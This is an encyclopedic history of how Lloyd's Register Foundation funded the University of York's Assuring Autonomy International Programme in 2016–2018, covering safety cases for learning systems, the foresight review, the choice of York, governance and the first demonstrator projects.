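# The founding of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, 2016–2018

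## The funder, the university and the safety problem

The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, in England, carried out research and gave grants for work on how to show that robots and autonomous systems are safe. It ran from 2018 to 2023 on about £12m. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, gave £10m of this and the university gave the rest. "Robotics and autonomous systems" is the field's name for machines and software that sense their surroundings, make decisions and act with limited or no human direction, such as driverless cars or ships without crews. According to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, the Programme paid for 26 demonstrator projects (studies of how to assure a real or prototype system in one industry) and published 169 peer-reviewed papers. Its successor is the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which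 Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* describes as a £10m partnership between the Foundation and the university.

### The safety case, and what learning does to it

Safety assurance means producing evidence and arguments to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In many British industries, this work usually produces a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a UK defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular setting. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a robot that helps residents of a retirement home may be physically the same as one in a factory, but the hazards differ, so each use needs its own safety case.

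Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator set a goal and left the operator to argue that the plant met it, rather than checking the plant against a list of rules. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules lag behind a fast-changing technology. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash of 1988. The approach is appealing for autonomous machines because the technology changes quickly and few settled rules exist.

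Habli and colleagues at York, who support the use of safety cases, concede that a safety case can become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft found. They also concede that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible rather than because anyone has shown conclusively that they work.

*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020), written from a project that the Programme funded, gives the example of a hospital pump that controls a patient's insulin. The imagined patient is a 68-year-old diabetic in intensive care with sepsis after pneumonia. Once barcodes confirm the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe, the pump programmes itself and starts the insulin without further human confirmation. It reads the patient's blood sugar continuously and sets the infusion rate to match. Within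 programmed limits, it also learns how much insulin the patient needs and begins to adjust the rate before the blood sugar changes. The smart pumps in use at the time could only run automatic checks, such as whether the drug and patient were the right ones.

A safety case for such a pump might start from the claim that it is acceptably safe for giving insulin to adults on a particular ward. Narrower claims would support it: that the pump cannot exceed a maximum rate, that it detects a faulty sensor, and that it alerts a nurse in time when it is losing control of a patient's blood sugar. Each would need its own evidence, perhaps laboratory tests for the first two and trials with nurses for the third.

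Traditionally, engineers do nearly all of this before the pump treats its first patient. They search for hazards, trace the causes, add controls and test them. Their conclusion then holds as long as the pump and the ward stay as they described them. That is a fair assumption for an ordinary pump, because it runs the same software on the ward as in the laboratory, and if the manufacturer changes the software, it can revise the case. The assumption fails for a pump that learns at the bedside. By the third day, the pump may be following a dosing rule that it worked out for itself and nobody has tested, so the laboratory results no longer quite describe the controller in use.

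Limits on the rates the pump can choose help prevent gross overdoses, whatever the pump learns, but a rate within those limits can still be wrong for a particular patient. In one of the cases that Sujan and colleagues work through, a septic patient needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual, and the pump misses this need even though it has managed such patients before. Limits tight enough to prevent this would remove most of the reason for letting the pump learn.

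The people around the pump also change, so an assumption about human supervision can become outdated even when the software stays the same. A safety case may count on a nurse to catch the pump's mistakes, for example. Sujan and colleagues cite a driving study in which researchers trained people on the limits of an autonomous car. Within a week, the participants came to rely on the car and spent most of their time reading or on their phones.

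In September 2018, Tim Kelly, a York professor and one of the Programme's leading members, told an audience that "classical safety processes cannot address operational learning" (Kelly, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, 2018). He asked whether engineers could do their reasoning before operation at all or whether it had to be dynamic. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), written by researchers elsewhere, similarly argues that traditional assurance cases suit only the period before deployment and may become obsolete once a system is running.

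Put that way, the claim is a little unfair to the older doctrine. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) repeats an earlier description of the assurance case as "a living, cradle-to-grave document", which engineers update during maintenance with evidence from operation. The textbook method therefore allowed for change, but it assumed that engineers would make the changes, at a pace they could keep up with. McDermid and colleagues take a milder position than Kelly's slide. They hold that autonomy adds to established safety methods without overturning them, which seems the better reading. Someone still has to look for the single fault that could kill the patient, but the older methods lack a way to keep the argument true while the pump goes on learning.

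The proposed remedy is a dynamic safety case, in which monitors check during operation whether the assumptions behind the argument still hold. This approach is still being researched. *I came, I saw, I certified* lists measuring confidence in such a case as an unsolved problem, and *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework for cases that change with the system.

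Systems that keep learning in operation are the hardest to assure, but other autonomous systems are difficult too. McDermid and colleagues attribute the good safety record of the driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway to their surroundings, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. A car on a public road has no such protection, and engineers cannot list everything it will meet. Machine learning adds to the difficulty even when training stops before the system goes into use. Engineers train the system on examples instead of defining the task directly, so they have no full specification to test it against.

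### The Foundation and its grants

Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that took an interest in this problem, dates from 2012. *It all adds up* (2017), its review of the year to June 2017, lists two charitable objects. One is to secure high technical standards in design, manufacture, maintenance and operation, to make life and property safer at sea, on land and in the air. The other is to advance public education, particularly in transport and engineering. The Foundation owns Lloyd's Register Group, a company with roots in 1760 that sells inspection, certification and safety advice. The Foundation therefore had a commercial interest in how autonomous machines come to be certified. Thomas Thune Andersen chaired both the Foundation and the Group.

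In 2016/17 the Foundation's income was £53.8m, of which £44m came from the Group's trading and the rest from investments. The Foundation put £40m back into the Group's shares to pay for acquisitions, including Acoura, a food-safety business, so it had much less to spend than the total suggests. A year later the trading income fell to almost nothing. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Curiosity, connected* (2018) gives it as £60,000 in one place and £0.1m in another, alongside £10.2m from investments. New grants rose only slightly, from £22.8m to £23.9m. Many of these were promises to pay over several years, so the Foundation did not need all the cash at once, but its giving still did not rise and fall with the Group's profits from one year to the next.

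The Foundation's rules for awarding grants in 2017 depended on size:

- The chief executive, Richard Clegg, could approve anything up to £250,000.
- The chair of the Grants Committee could approve awards between £250,000 and £500,000.
- Anything larger went to the Grants Committee and then to the board of trustees, which met quarterly and took the final decision.

York's £10m grant was twenty times the Foundation's top threshold, so the trustees had to approve it. Grant holders had to file staged reports, which the Foundation used to track delivery against the agreed objectives and monitor public benefit.

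The Foundation also classified its awards by who had initiated them. It led "directive" awards itself, while "responsive" awards answered unsolicited approaches. In 2016/17 it counted 46% of new awards as directive and 54% as responsive; in 2017/18 the directive share was 95%. Clegg described the 21 grants of 2016/17 as split roughly evenly between the two kinds by value. Nearly nine-tenths of the money went to two awards of £10m each, one to York and one to the UK's Health and Safety Executive for a project on accident data. An even split is therefore possible only if the Foundation counted one of the two as responsive. York's looks the more directive, since it followed from a review that the Foundation had commissioned, but the labels show only roughly who set the agenda.

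The review of robotics and autonomous systems, which named assurance among the needs of the field, was the fifth in a series of foresight reviews, expert reports that Lloyd's Register Foundation commissions to find where its money could improve safety. When the Foundation launched the review in October 2016, it listed the results of earlier reviews. A 2014 review of big data had led to £10m for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Another 2014 review, on nanotechnology, had led to £9m for three international consortia. A 2015 review of resilience engineering had led to a £10m programme with the engineering firm Arup, which the Foundation announced on the same day it launched the robotics review.

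The rough size of the next grant was predictable from the earlier ones, and so to some extent was its form, because some of the earlier hosts passed money or work on to others. The International Consortium on Nanotechnology had approved 27 PhD studentships by mid-2017, and the Arup programme's first call for research proposals, in January 2017, drew more than 70. Clegg later said the Foundation preferred large awards because it wanted to avoid spreading itself too thinly. Its bigger commitments ran to £10–15m, with plans covering five to ten years, and grant holders could use them to attract other funders. Staffing probably mattered as well. The Foundation had sixteen or seventeen employees to look after live grants worth £100m, and Clegg called resourcing "a key challenge". A single host that ran its own calls and supervised its own projects would leave those employees with much less to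 do.

The Foundation usually carried out a foresight review before making a grant, but there was at least one exception. In 2016 it gave the National University of Singapore £10m over five years for an institute on the public understanding of risk, to which the university added £11m. The institute opened that October, but the expert panel for the foresight review on the same subject met in March 2017. A foresight review could therefore help the Foundation steer a programme it had already decided to fund, as well as help it choose one.

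### York before 2017

York's claim to the work rested on its long record in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill. When the University of York (2017) announced the Programme, it cited 30 years of research and training in the field. The Programme's director, John McDermid, had been at York for about that long, having become Professor of Software Engineering there in 1987. According to Rapita Systems, a software company that later made him its chairman, he set up the university's research group in high-integrity systems. The University of York's *Professor John McDermid* lists Rolls-Royce, the Ministry of Defence, NASA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies he has advised. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), McDermid recalled that his first work on safety-critical software, some 40 years earlier, included investigating the fatal failure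 of a computer-controlled medical device.

The group is best known for the standard way of drawing a safety case. According to the University of York's *High Integrity Systems Research Group*, the group developed the goal structuring notation, a diagram in which a main claim branches into smaller claims until each one rests on a piece of evidence. Engineers in many countries and industries use it. Kelly had also taught courses at York to students and people from industry since 1995. This record made York a strong candidate for any programme on assurance, but it also meant York was already committed to safety cases. A funder that picked York was backing them as the way to handle autonomy, even though there are doubts about how well anyone has tested them.

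York's researchers had also started work on the harder problem before the Foundation's money arrived. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, by Radu Calinescu of York and colleagues, dealt with software that alters itself while it runs. It appeared in March 2017, when the Foundation was holding workshops to choose the focus of its robotics programme.

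## From the 2016 review to the choice of York

### The review and its panel

The robotics review began in January 2016, when its five principal authors met to plan it. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University and director of the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, led the group. Rob Buckingham headed RACE, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's robotics centre, and Tony Prescott directed the Sheffield Centre for Robotics. David Bisset and Geoff Pegman ran the private firms iTechnic and R U Robots. All five knew a great deal about building robots, but none held a post in safety engineering or certification.

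The Foundation paid for the work and took part in it. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Invitation to contribute to the Lloyd's Register Foundation RAS Foresight Review Survey* lists seven members of the review team: the five authors, plus Richard Clegg and Ruth Boumphrey, the Foundation's director of research. The team started from eight themes: system design, asset protection, big data, local data, public attitudes, regulation and procurement, human and social factors, and the internet. Assurance was not a separate theme, though regulation and asset protection came close.

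Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Welcome to our first newsletter of 2016* (2016) set out a tight timetable, with an open consultation in February, an invitation-only workshop on 3 and 4 March, and the team's report due by the end of April. Publication was delayed until October.

According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016), 14 people from outside the Foundation attended the workshop at its London offices. They included a manager from Dyson, a lawyer, a sociologist, an ethicist from Yale and the government's scientific adviser on national security. Three worked for organisations that already held large grants from the Foundation or soon would: Arup, the National University of Singapore and the engineering research company TWI.

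Another nine participants came from the funder and its company. Clegg, Boumphrey and Jan Przydatek, a programme leader, represented the Foundation. The other six worked for Lloyd's Register Group, in areas such as energy research, naval shipping and electrical systems. These nine made up about a third of the 28 people named as authors or participants, and probably had most of the practical experience of certifying machinery. No safety regulator sent anyone, and no York researcher is named as an author or participant.

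The review lists 36 respondents to the online consultation by name but doesn't give their employers, so it is unclear whether York staff contributed. At least one respondent, Gary Pogson, was close to the funder. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2017) identifies him in its February newsletter as an employee of Lloyd's Register Group.

### Nine priorities and a "white space"

The Foundation had asked where robots could improve safety and where its own money could make a difference. Lane's group answered with nine priorities under four headings:

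- Openness and sharing covered common standards for data on the condition of plant and structures, open sets of such data for researchers, and shared services through which robots could look up maintenance records and procedures.
- Assurance and certification covered assets that certify themselves in operation, and systems that learn.
- Security and resilience covered cybersecurity and affordable ways to keep robot software sound.
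- Public trust, understanding and skills covered ethical frameworks and the training of people to work with robots.

"Assurance" here meant both using robots to help show that a ship's hull or a pipeline is sound and showing that the robots themselves are safe. Self-certification mainly concerns the first meaning.

The review gives the example of a pressure vessel in an oil or gas plant. Closing the valves does not make the vessel safe to enter, so workers have to disconnect it from the plant and vent it before someone in protective equipment can climb in to clean it, inspect it and make any repairs. Workers then seal, test and reconnect it. The plant loses output throughout. Because inspection is expensive and risky, companies usually do it at fixed intervals. Robots built into the plant could take measurements far more often, while the plant was running, and the vessel could in effect renew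 its own certificate.

Lane's group conceded that this might not meet every existing certification requirement. They expected certifiers to move towards estimating the probability of a critical failure, and they suggested starting with ageing assets that their owners wanted to keep in service longer. They also proposed a small trial to find the pitfalls, and talks with regulators. If regulators accepted the idea, it would disrupt the assurance industry, from which Lloyd's Register Group earned its income.

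A self-certifying vessel is only as trustworthy as the robot that inspects it. If the robot learns from thousands of images what harmless corrosion looks like, and learns it wrongly, it could pass steel that a human inspector would have rejected. At least for robots of this kind, self-certification therefore depends on knowing how to assure a machine that learns.

The review explains why that is difficult. A robot's planning software typically chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as reaching for an object, and its sensors supply details such as the object's position. The robot can vary these details and the order of the actions, but not the actions themselves. A robot that learns could also rewrite an action that kept failing. This would be very useful in an unmapped place, but without control over what the robot learned, nobody could predict what it would do.

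Certifiers need a specification to test against. Engineers could let the robot learn first, then switch learning off before the tests and keep it off afterwards. The certificate would then apply to the robot in use, but the robot would lose some of the benefit of learning. If learning stayed on, the robot might learn something that undermined the performance the tests had confirmed.

Engineers could also collect data from robots in service, retrain them periodically and repeat the tests before each update, though the review does not discuss this option. It would suit a warehouse robot better than the insulin pump described earlier, which has to adapt to one patient within days. Retraining also does not address the other problem that Lane's group raised, which was how to verify a robot for situations nobody has foreseen. They offered no solution and called for a more detailed investigation.

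They also rejected the usual fallback of having a human take over when the machine is stuck. Citing the 2009 Air France crash in the Atlantic, they argued that people who have not been following events cannot suddenly step in and decide well. It may be safer for the robot to carry on, or to pause in a controlled way, even though it will sometimes fail. Safety then depends more on the machine's own decisions. Yet none of the nine priorities deals with handing control to a human.

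The review's forecasts made assurance look urgent. It predicted that machine learning would keep improving robots' perception and control over the next five years, but that ways of assuring learning systems would take five to ten years to emerge. On that timetable, manufacturers would be selling learning robots before anyone had an established way to certify them.

However, the review's stated reason for making most of its recommendations in assurance was that this was a "white space" where the Foundation could add value. Governments and companies were already paying for work on sensing, control and planning. The European Union was investing €700m in robotics, and the UK had invested more than £200m since 2014. Another £10m would have made little difference to those efforts but could achieve much more in a neglected field.

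That is a sensible way for a small funder to choose a subject, but the evidence that nobody else was working on assurance is weak. The review gives no figures for existing spending on assurance research. Of the 38 items on its reading list, many concern jobs, ethics or national strategies, and none has safety assurance in its title. The review doesn't mention safety cases, although York had long worked on them. The field may have looked emptier to roboticists than it would have to safety engineers. There was still a gap, but the review shows that the problem was unsolved, not that nobody was working on it.

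### The call and the workshops

Lloyd's Register Foundation followed the review with an open call for expressions of interest, which closed on 28 February 2017. It ranked the nine priorities before hearing from respondents. In its announcement, it listed four as its primary focus: asset self-certification, assurance of learning systems, software integrity and shared curation of robots' knowledge. It listed the other five (data standards, open data sets, cybersecurity, ethical frameworks and skills) as "other areas of interest". The announcement does not explain the ranking.

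The Foundation used the call to find out who was active in these areas, with a view to working together "in a network or programme". It also asked about other organisations' relevant projects so that it could build on them and avoid duplicating them. The announcement mentioned no sum of money. The Foundation would still consider late replies, but their senders might miss early opportunities. The February newsletter likewise invited organisations to "register with us", whereas another item in the same issue, on Arup's resilience programme, asked for research proposals.

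The Foundation received about 80 replies from around the world and invited a cross-section of the respondents to one of two workshops at its London offices in March. In its April newsletter, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2017) reported that participants from different industries widely agreed that the review had picked the right priorities. Their agreement is weak support, because they had answered a notice listing those same priorities and might hope for a grant.

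More importantly, the newsletter reports that the workshops identified a common obstacle to wider use of autonomy, which was the difficulty of assuring it. Participants wanted an independent, practical and authoritative framework that would bring technologists, industry and regulators together, work across sectors and lead to solutions quickly. The newsletter does not state how many people attended or who they were, and the funder's account is the only evidence of how far they agreed.

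Assurance became the subject of the programme at this stage, and the workshops changed what the term meant. Much of the 2016 review was about robots that inspect other equipment, a natural interest for an owner of an inspection company. By April 2017 the central problem was how to assure autonomous systems in any industry.

Later accounts tend to leave this stage out. Lloyd's Register Foundation, in its description of the present Centre for Assuring Autonomy, goes straight from the review's recommendations to the partnership with York. When the University of York (2017) announced the Programme, it credited the review with identifying assurance and regulation as one of the biggest obstacles to gaining the benefits of robots. That claim fits the workshops better than the review, which treated assurance as a serious problem but also gave prominence to public trust, skills and investment risk.

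### The selection of York

By 30 June 2017 Lloyd's Register Foundation had awarded York £10m. In its review of that year, the Foundation said the grant would bring together developers of autonomous systems and the people responsible for assuring their safety to develop a framework that "tests and evolves routes to acceptance". This is close to what workshop participants had asked for.

In the four months between the call's closing date and the end of the award year, the Foundation sorted the replies, held the workshops, chose a subject, found a host and secured its trustees' approval. This is quick for a £10m grant, and it suggests that the Foundation had York in mind by the time of the workshops or very soon afterwards, though no published document confirms this. The Foundation was slow to publicise the award. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Monthly news bulletin issue 07/2017* (2017) came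 out just after the award year ended and does not mention it. The university announced the award on 9 November.

The Foundation has not published its reasons or criteria for choosing York. It has not said whether it considered other hosts, or whether York was among the 80 or so that answered the call. In the November announcement, Clegg explained why assurance matters to the Foundation but not why York should lead the work. Kevin Daffey of Rolls-Royce gave the warmest praise, calling York an international leader in research on safety-critical systems. Rolls-Royce knew the subject well, but York's John McDermid had advised the company.

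York's long record in the field is the most likely reason the Foundation chose it, because the workshops had called for something authoritative that worked across industries. York also had no one on the 2016 panel. This counts in the Foundation's favour, because the university did not help write the recommendations that led to its grant, unless its staff did so through the consultation.

The Foundation had recently filled a similar role by open competition. Early in 2016 it advertised for a director and a host institution for its resilience engineering programme, which was also to receive £10m over an initial five years. Applications closed on 10 March, and the programme launched with Arup seven months later, in October. In the robotics case, just over eight months passed between the closing date and the public announcement. The 2017 process produced a decision by the end of June, but it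 did not lead to a faster public announcement.

The approach also let eighty organisations register an interest with little effort, whereas a full competition would have required many of them to write long bids with a small chance of success. The Foundation could hear from people in the field before it fixed the subject. If it had advertised for a host straight after the review, it might have ended up with a programme on self-certifying oil platforms, or with nine small projects on nine priorities. Few institutions could have led a programme on assurance across several industries, so a competition might well have picked York anyway.

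The Foundation gave up the chance to compare competing proposals. Organisations could not have known from the announcement of the call that a £10m grant was at stake, so a strong candidate may have sent a short note or nothing at all. A rival to York might have based its proposal mainly on mathematical proof of software behaviour or large-scale testing instead of safety cases, and the trustees could have asked each side to defend its approach. If they did so privately, there is no public record of it.

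Direct invitation is now one of the Foundation's standard routes to funding. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Applying for funding* explains that applicants may respond to a public call or apply by invitation, in which case a case officer guides them. In York's case, the Foundation could have taken a middle course. It already had the details of about 80 interested organisations, and once the workshops had settled the subject, it could have asked three or four of them for short outline bids against published criteria. This might have added a few weeks, but the programme did not start until January 2018.

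## Setting up the Programme: money, aims, governance and first projects

### Dates

Accounts of the Programme give different starting dates because they refer to different steps. The Foundation counted York's £10m among its awards for the year to 30 June 2017, but its grant data, on 360Giving's public database page *University of York*, date the award 12 October 2017. Perhaps the trustees approved the money before the summer and the two sides agreed terms in the autumn. The university announced the partnership on 9 November. According to Kelly, the five-year contract ran from January 2018. The Programme officially launched on 5 July 2018.

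The end date also moved. A five-year programme starting in January 2018 would have ended in December 2022, but the University of York counts six years of work, up to 2023. 360Giving dates the second award to York, of just under £4m, to January 2024, so the original £10m apparently covered the extra year. On its page about the successor centre, Lloyd's Register Foundation treats the two grants as one project worth £13.9m and running from 2017 to 2028.

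### The £12m

The Foundation pledged £10m and the university about £2m, which Kelly said was for "management and leadership". The announcements do not show how much of York's share was cash. Universities often make such contributions in staff time, and if York did, the Programme had little more than £10m to spend on research and outside projects.

The National University of Singapore (NUS) contributed far more to its own partnership with the Foundation. NUS (2016) reported adding £11m to the risk institute, or £1.10 for every pound from the Foundation, compared with about 20p at York. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk* gives the university's contribution as £10m, but that figure covers only the institute's endowment fund, so the other £1m may have gone elsewhere.

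In Singapore, the Foundation and the university combined part of the Foundation's grant with university money in the endowment, to pay indefinitely for a professorship, fellowships, visiting posts and PhD scholarships at the institute. 360Giving's *Lloyd's Register Foundation Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk* gives the grant a term of 120 months from January 2017, twice the length of York's contract.

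An endowment would have left York with much less to spend each year. At a 4% return, £10m would yield £400,000 a year, which is less than the average cost of the Programme's first demonstrator projects. Spending the whole grant over five years gave York £2m a year. York also needed permanent posts less than the new Singapore institute did, because it already had an established research group. But the Programme would need more money to continue its work after the grant ran out.

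Demonstrator projects eventually took a large share of the budget. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts the total value of all 26 at over £5.5m. If that figure excludes contributions from partners, the projects took a little under half of the £12m.

### Aims and strands of work

John McDermid said the Programme aimed to help society benefit from robots by making their adoption "safe, assured and regulated". When the University of York announced the Programme, it said that some of the organisations advancing the technology did not know established safety engineering practice. Regulators also needed rules flexible enough for machines that were still changing. The Programme therefore had to teach robot developers existing methods as well as invent new ones.

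By September 2018, the work had four strands, according to Kelly. One was research on assurance and regulation to support the demonstrator projects. Another was fundamental research on questions that no single project was likely to settle, such as how to assure deep learning, track risks that change during operation and build dynamic safety cases. The Programme also planned education and training for people working in robotics and in safety, and supported an international community of researchers, companies and regulators.

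Kelly called this way of working "bottom up". The team meant to draw its guidance largely from particular machines, rather than draft general principles first and then try them out. This would make the guidance more likely to be usable, but lessons from a hospital pump might be of little use to someone building a digger. To limit this risk, the Programme asked applicants for results that would matter in more than one industry.

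All four strands contributed to the Body of Knowledge, the Programme's free online guidance, or drew on it. According to University of York's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence in robotics* (2019), the team organised it around objectives in several areas:

- working out how a system must behave in order to be safe
- developing a system that people can trust to behave that way
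- understanding and controlling unsafe behaviour that may still arise
- gaining approval to operate.

Each demonstrator had to address at least one objective. A team working on an infusion pump might, for instance, find a good way to test whether nurses notice an alarm in time. A carmaker with a similar problem would be unlikely to read a paper on intensive care, but could find the method if it were filed under the objective of controlling unsafe behaviour.

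### York as researcher and funder

The Programme intended other organisations to do significant parts of the work. Kelly's reasons were that York had neither the money nor the expertise to solve the problems alone, and that many of the problems crossed borders. An autonomous ship, for example, may cross from one country's waters into another's, so separate national solutions would be of limited use. Foreign partners could supply methods that York lacked and help persuade their own industries and regulators to adopt the results.

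The team also joined projects funded from other sources. York worked with Fraunhofer in Kaiserslautern, LAAS in Toulouse and KU Leuven in a European training network, in which every doctoral student was to have supervisors from two institutions. The network's proposed topics included moving safety cases "from design time to run time" and building assurance arguments for machine learning, both close to the Programme's fundamental research. The team also planned a feasibility study with Harper Adams, an agricultural university in England, on the safety of a combine harvester and tractor operating autonomously, and hoped it would lead to a full demonstrator. The team had also met four publicly funded British research hubs on robots for nuclear, space and maritime work.

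York funded work by others as well as doing its own research. Its staff defined the problems, invited proposals and compiled the guidance that came out of the projects. They also took part in some of the projects, and York was listed as a partner in two of the five awards it announced in July 2019.

York had good reasons to take part, since its researchers could learn from projects as they ran and many robotics teams had no safety specialist. But applicants that planned to work with York might have had an advantage over others, and the Programme had an interest in the success of projects it was also supposed to judge. Small fields often have such conflicts of interest, and funders usually manage them by using outside reviewers and keeping staff who have a stake in a project out of decisions about it.

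### The critical barriers

To decide which problems to work on, the team drew up a list of critical barriers. These were problems that, if unsolved, could keep a safe system out of use or let an unsafe one into use. The 14 that Kelly listed in September 2018 fall roughly into four groups:

- Four concern the machine's own behaviour: how it adapts, how to keep it within set limits, how to monitor it and how it can explain its decisions.
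- Another four concern people: how they interact with robots, how they take back control (handover), how much risk they will accept and how they investigate accidents and lesser incidents.
- Evidence accounts for four more: how to train and test AI, what part simulation should play, how to check that the specification describes what people need (validation) and how to check that the system meets it (verification).
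- The remaining two are use across different industries and the behaviour of several systems working together.

Some items on the list are technical, and others, such as risk acceptance, are largely social. Almost any serious proposal on robot safety would fit somewhere on it, so the list did more to sort proposals than to exclude them.

Handover, when an autonomous system returns control to a person, is an example of a barrier. The 2016 review had raised this problem, and the Programme later funded Safe-SCAD, a project on handover in cars, with the University of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon University and York as partners.

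Suppose a car is driving itself at 70 miles an hour and its driver needs ten seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. The car covers about 310 metres in that time, so it has to identify a situation it can't handle from that far away. A safety case for the car would need evidence that it can do so, that drivers take over within ten seconds, and that the car can do something safe if the driver doesn't respond. The evidence on drivers is especially hard to get because recovery time depends on what the driver was doing, and may range from two seconds for someone watching the road to far more than ten for someone asleep.

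Without such evidence, a regulator might ban a car that would have prevented accidents, or accept the driver as a backup and allow a car whose driver is reading a book. According to the University of York, Safe-SCAD set out to study how a car can safely hand control back to a safety driver, taking into account the driver's awareness of the situation, machine learning and how people monitor automated systems. The project therefore also touched on at least two other barriers, monitoring and human-robot interaction.

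### The team and its governance

By September 2018, McDermid led a team of 18, including himself. The senior academics included Kelly, Radu Calinescu, Ibrahim Habli, Rob Alexander and Mark Nicholson. Some of their roles appear only in later sources. The University of York's *Project team* describes Habli as co-leader of the Programme's research, and the University of Sheffield's *Dr Radu Calinescu* describes Calinescu as leader of the Programme's theme on the safety of AI. Ana MacIntosh, another member of the 2018 team, is now director of strategic programmes at the successor centre.

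Much less is public about who supervised them. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018) reports that the Programme had "rapidly established its governance structure and processes" but does not describe either. The university's announcements and calls do not name a board, an advisory committee or a panel for selecting projects. The Foundation's general rules required York to file staged progress reports, but there is no public account of what the Foundation asked for in this case or how it responded.

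The public record for Singapore is only slightly better. According to 360Giving, the university there was to set up "the necessary governance, planning and leadership structures" in partnership with the Foundation. The Foundation may well have left governance largely to the host universities. Governance mattered more at York, which was going to give much of the money to others. The Programme may have had a selection panel with outside members, but without a published description, outsiders cannot tell how it handled bids that included York staff.

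### The first five demonstrators

Kelly named five initial projects in September 2018:

- Bristol Robotics led a project on assistive robots in healthcare. The Foundation described it as concerning robots that move around hospitals, where they would have to share space with patients and staff.
- Volvo Construction Equipment was the industrial lead for a Swedish project on construction machines that work together. The setting was open-cast mining, where each machine may be safe alone but dangerous in combination with others.
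- Machining Centres Europe, in Italy, led work on robots that work with people in flexible manufacturing, where tasks change often. The main concern was how to keep people safe as they interact with the robot.
- The intensive care unit at Derby Hospital was the base for a project on autonomous medication management. It dealt with how much autonomy to give infusion pumps, as in the insulin example described earlier.
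- Adelard, a British consultancy that specialises in safety cases, led a project on autonomous road vehicles, with vehicles in Japan.

The five projects were worth about £2.2m in total, an average of £440,000 each. They differed widely in their settings and the people at risk, which suited the Programme's aim of finding lessons that would apply across industries.

Sources from mid-2018 list only four projects. The Lloyd's Register Foundation review, which covers the year to June 2018, leaves out the one on road vehicles. The University of York's *Launch of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (2018) records that the "first four demonstrators" presented their plans on 5 July. The simplest explanation is that the Programme agreed the Adelard project between the launch and Kelly's talk in September.

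Even then, the Programme was still finalising the contracts. In its review, the Foundation had referred to "awarded funding" for the first four projects, but it evidently meant that York had chosen them, since it expected the first demonstrators to begin in 2018/19. Choosing partners and agreeing terms therefore took up much of the Programme's first year.

### The July 2018 call

At the launch, McDermid announced a new call for proposals. According to the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018), it offered up to ten awards of between £100,000 and £500,000, with a deadline of 9 September. Kelly called it the second demonstrator call, so the initial projects presumably came from an earlier one.

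Companies, universities and groups of organisations anywhere in the world could apply. The University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018), issued the following day, lists six conditions. Applicants had to address a critical barrier, propose new work that could be evaluated during and after the project, and build on existing work to produce something they could use in trials. They also had to include possible ways to assure or regulate the technology, produce results relevant to other industries and technologies, and involve regulators.

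The requirement to build on existing work probably excluded more applicants than the list of barriers did. £500,000 would pay for only a small part of designing a new robot, so the Programme needed applicants who already had a finished or nearly finished one. This favoured established laboratories and manufacturers. A small company with a promising assurance method but no robot to test it on would have had to find a partner within nine weeks.

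Ten awards at the maximum would have cost £5m, half of the Foundation's grant. In July 2019, the University of York announced five awards worth just over £1.2m, an average of about £240,000:

- The University of Oxford was to build vehicles or robots that could assess their own abilities and explain their decisions.
- The Australian National University was to develop a safety rating for autonomous systems, similar to the crash-test ratings for new cars.
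- The University of Sheffield and York were to study how to make uncaged factory robots safe for the people working beside them.
- The universities of Virginia, Carnegie Mellon and York were to work on Safe-SCAD.
- The University of Hertfordshire was to test whether a robot's social credibility affects how well it performs its safety functions. Its award was for a feasibility project.

The July 2018 call is the most likely source of these awards, although the announcement does not identify the call. The number of awards and their average value fit its terms, and ten months is a plausible time for assessing bids and agreeing contracts. The Programme probably made few other awards between the call and the announcement, because the university put all its investment so far at "almost £3 million", of which less than £1.8m came before these five awards. The Hertfordshire project may have been funded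 outside the 2018 call, which did not mention feasibility projects.

The running total does not match the separate figures. The first five projects, at £2.2m, and the new ones, at £1.2m, should add up to £3.4m. The university does not explain the difference, but it may have left out one of the first five projects. Four projects at the early average of £440,000 would come to £1.76m, which would bring the total to just under £3m.

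Later demonstrators were generally smaller. If all 26 cost about £5.5m and the first five took £2.2m, the other 21 averaged roughly £157,000 each. Smaller awards could help the Programme reach more industries, but each would pay for fewer trials on real equipment.

### Difficulties in the first year

In September 2018, Kelly called the Programme "extremely challenging" and its first steps promising. The education strand was still at the planning and recruitment stage. The team was working out what a master's-level course should cover and, in the meantime, concentrated on awareness sessions for senior staff.

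The technical problems were harder to plan for. Kelly described many of them as ill-structured and without known solutions. One was how to understand what an AI system had learned well enough to judge whether it was safe. Another was how to assure a machine's normal behaviour, because safety engineers had traditionally concentrated on failures. Engineers can trace a brake failure and add a backup, but a self-driving car can mistake a cyclist for a shadow even when every part works as designed.

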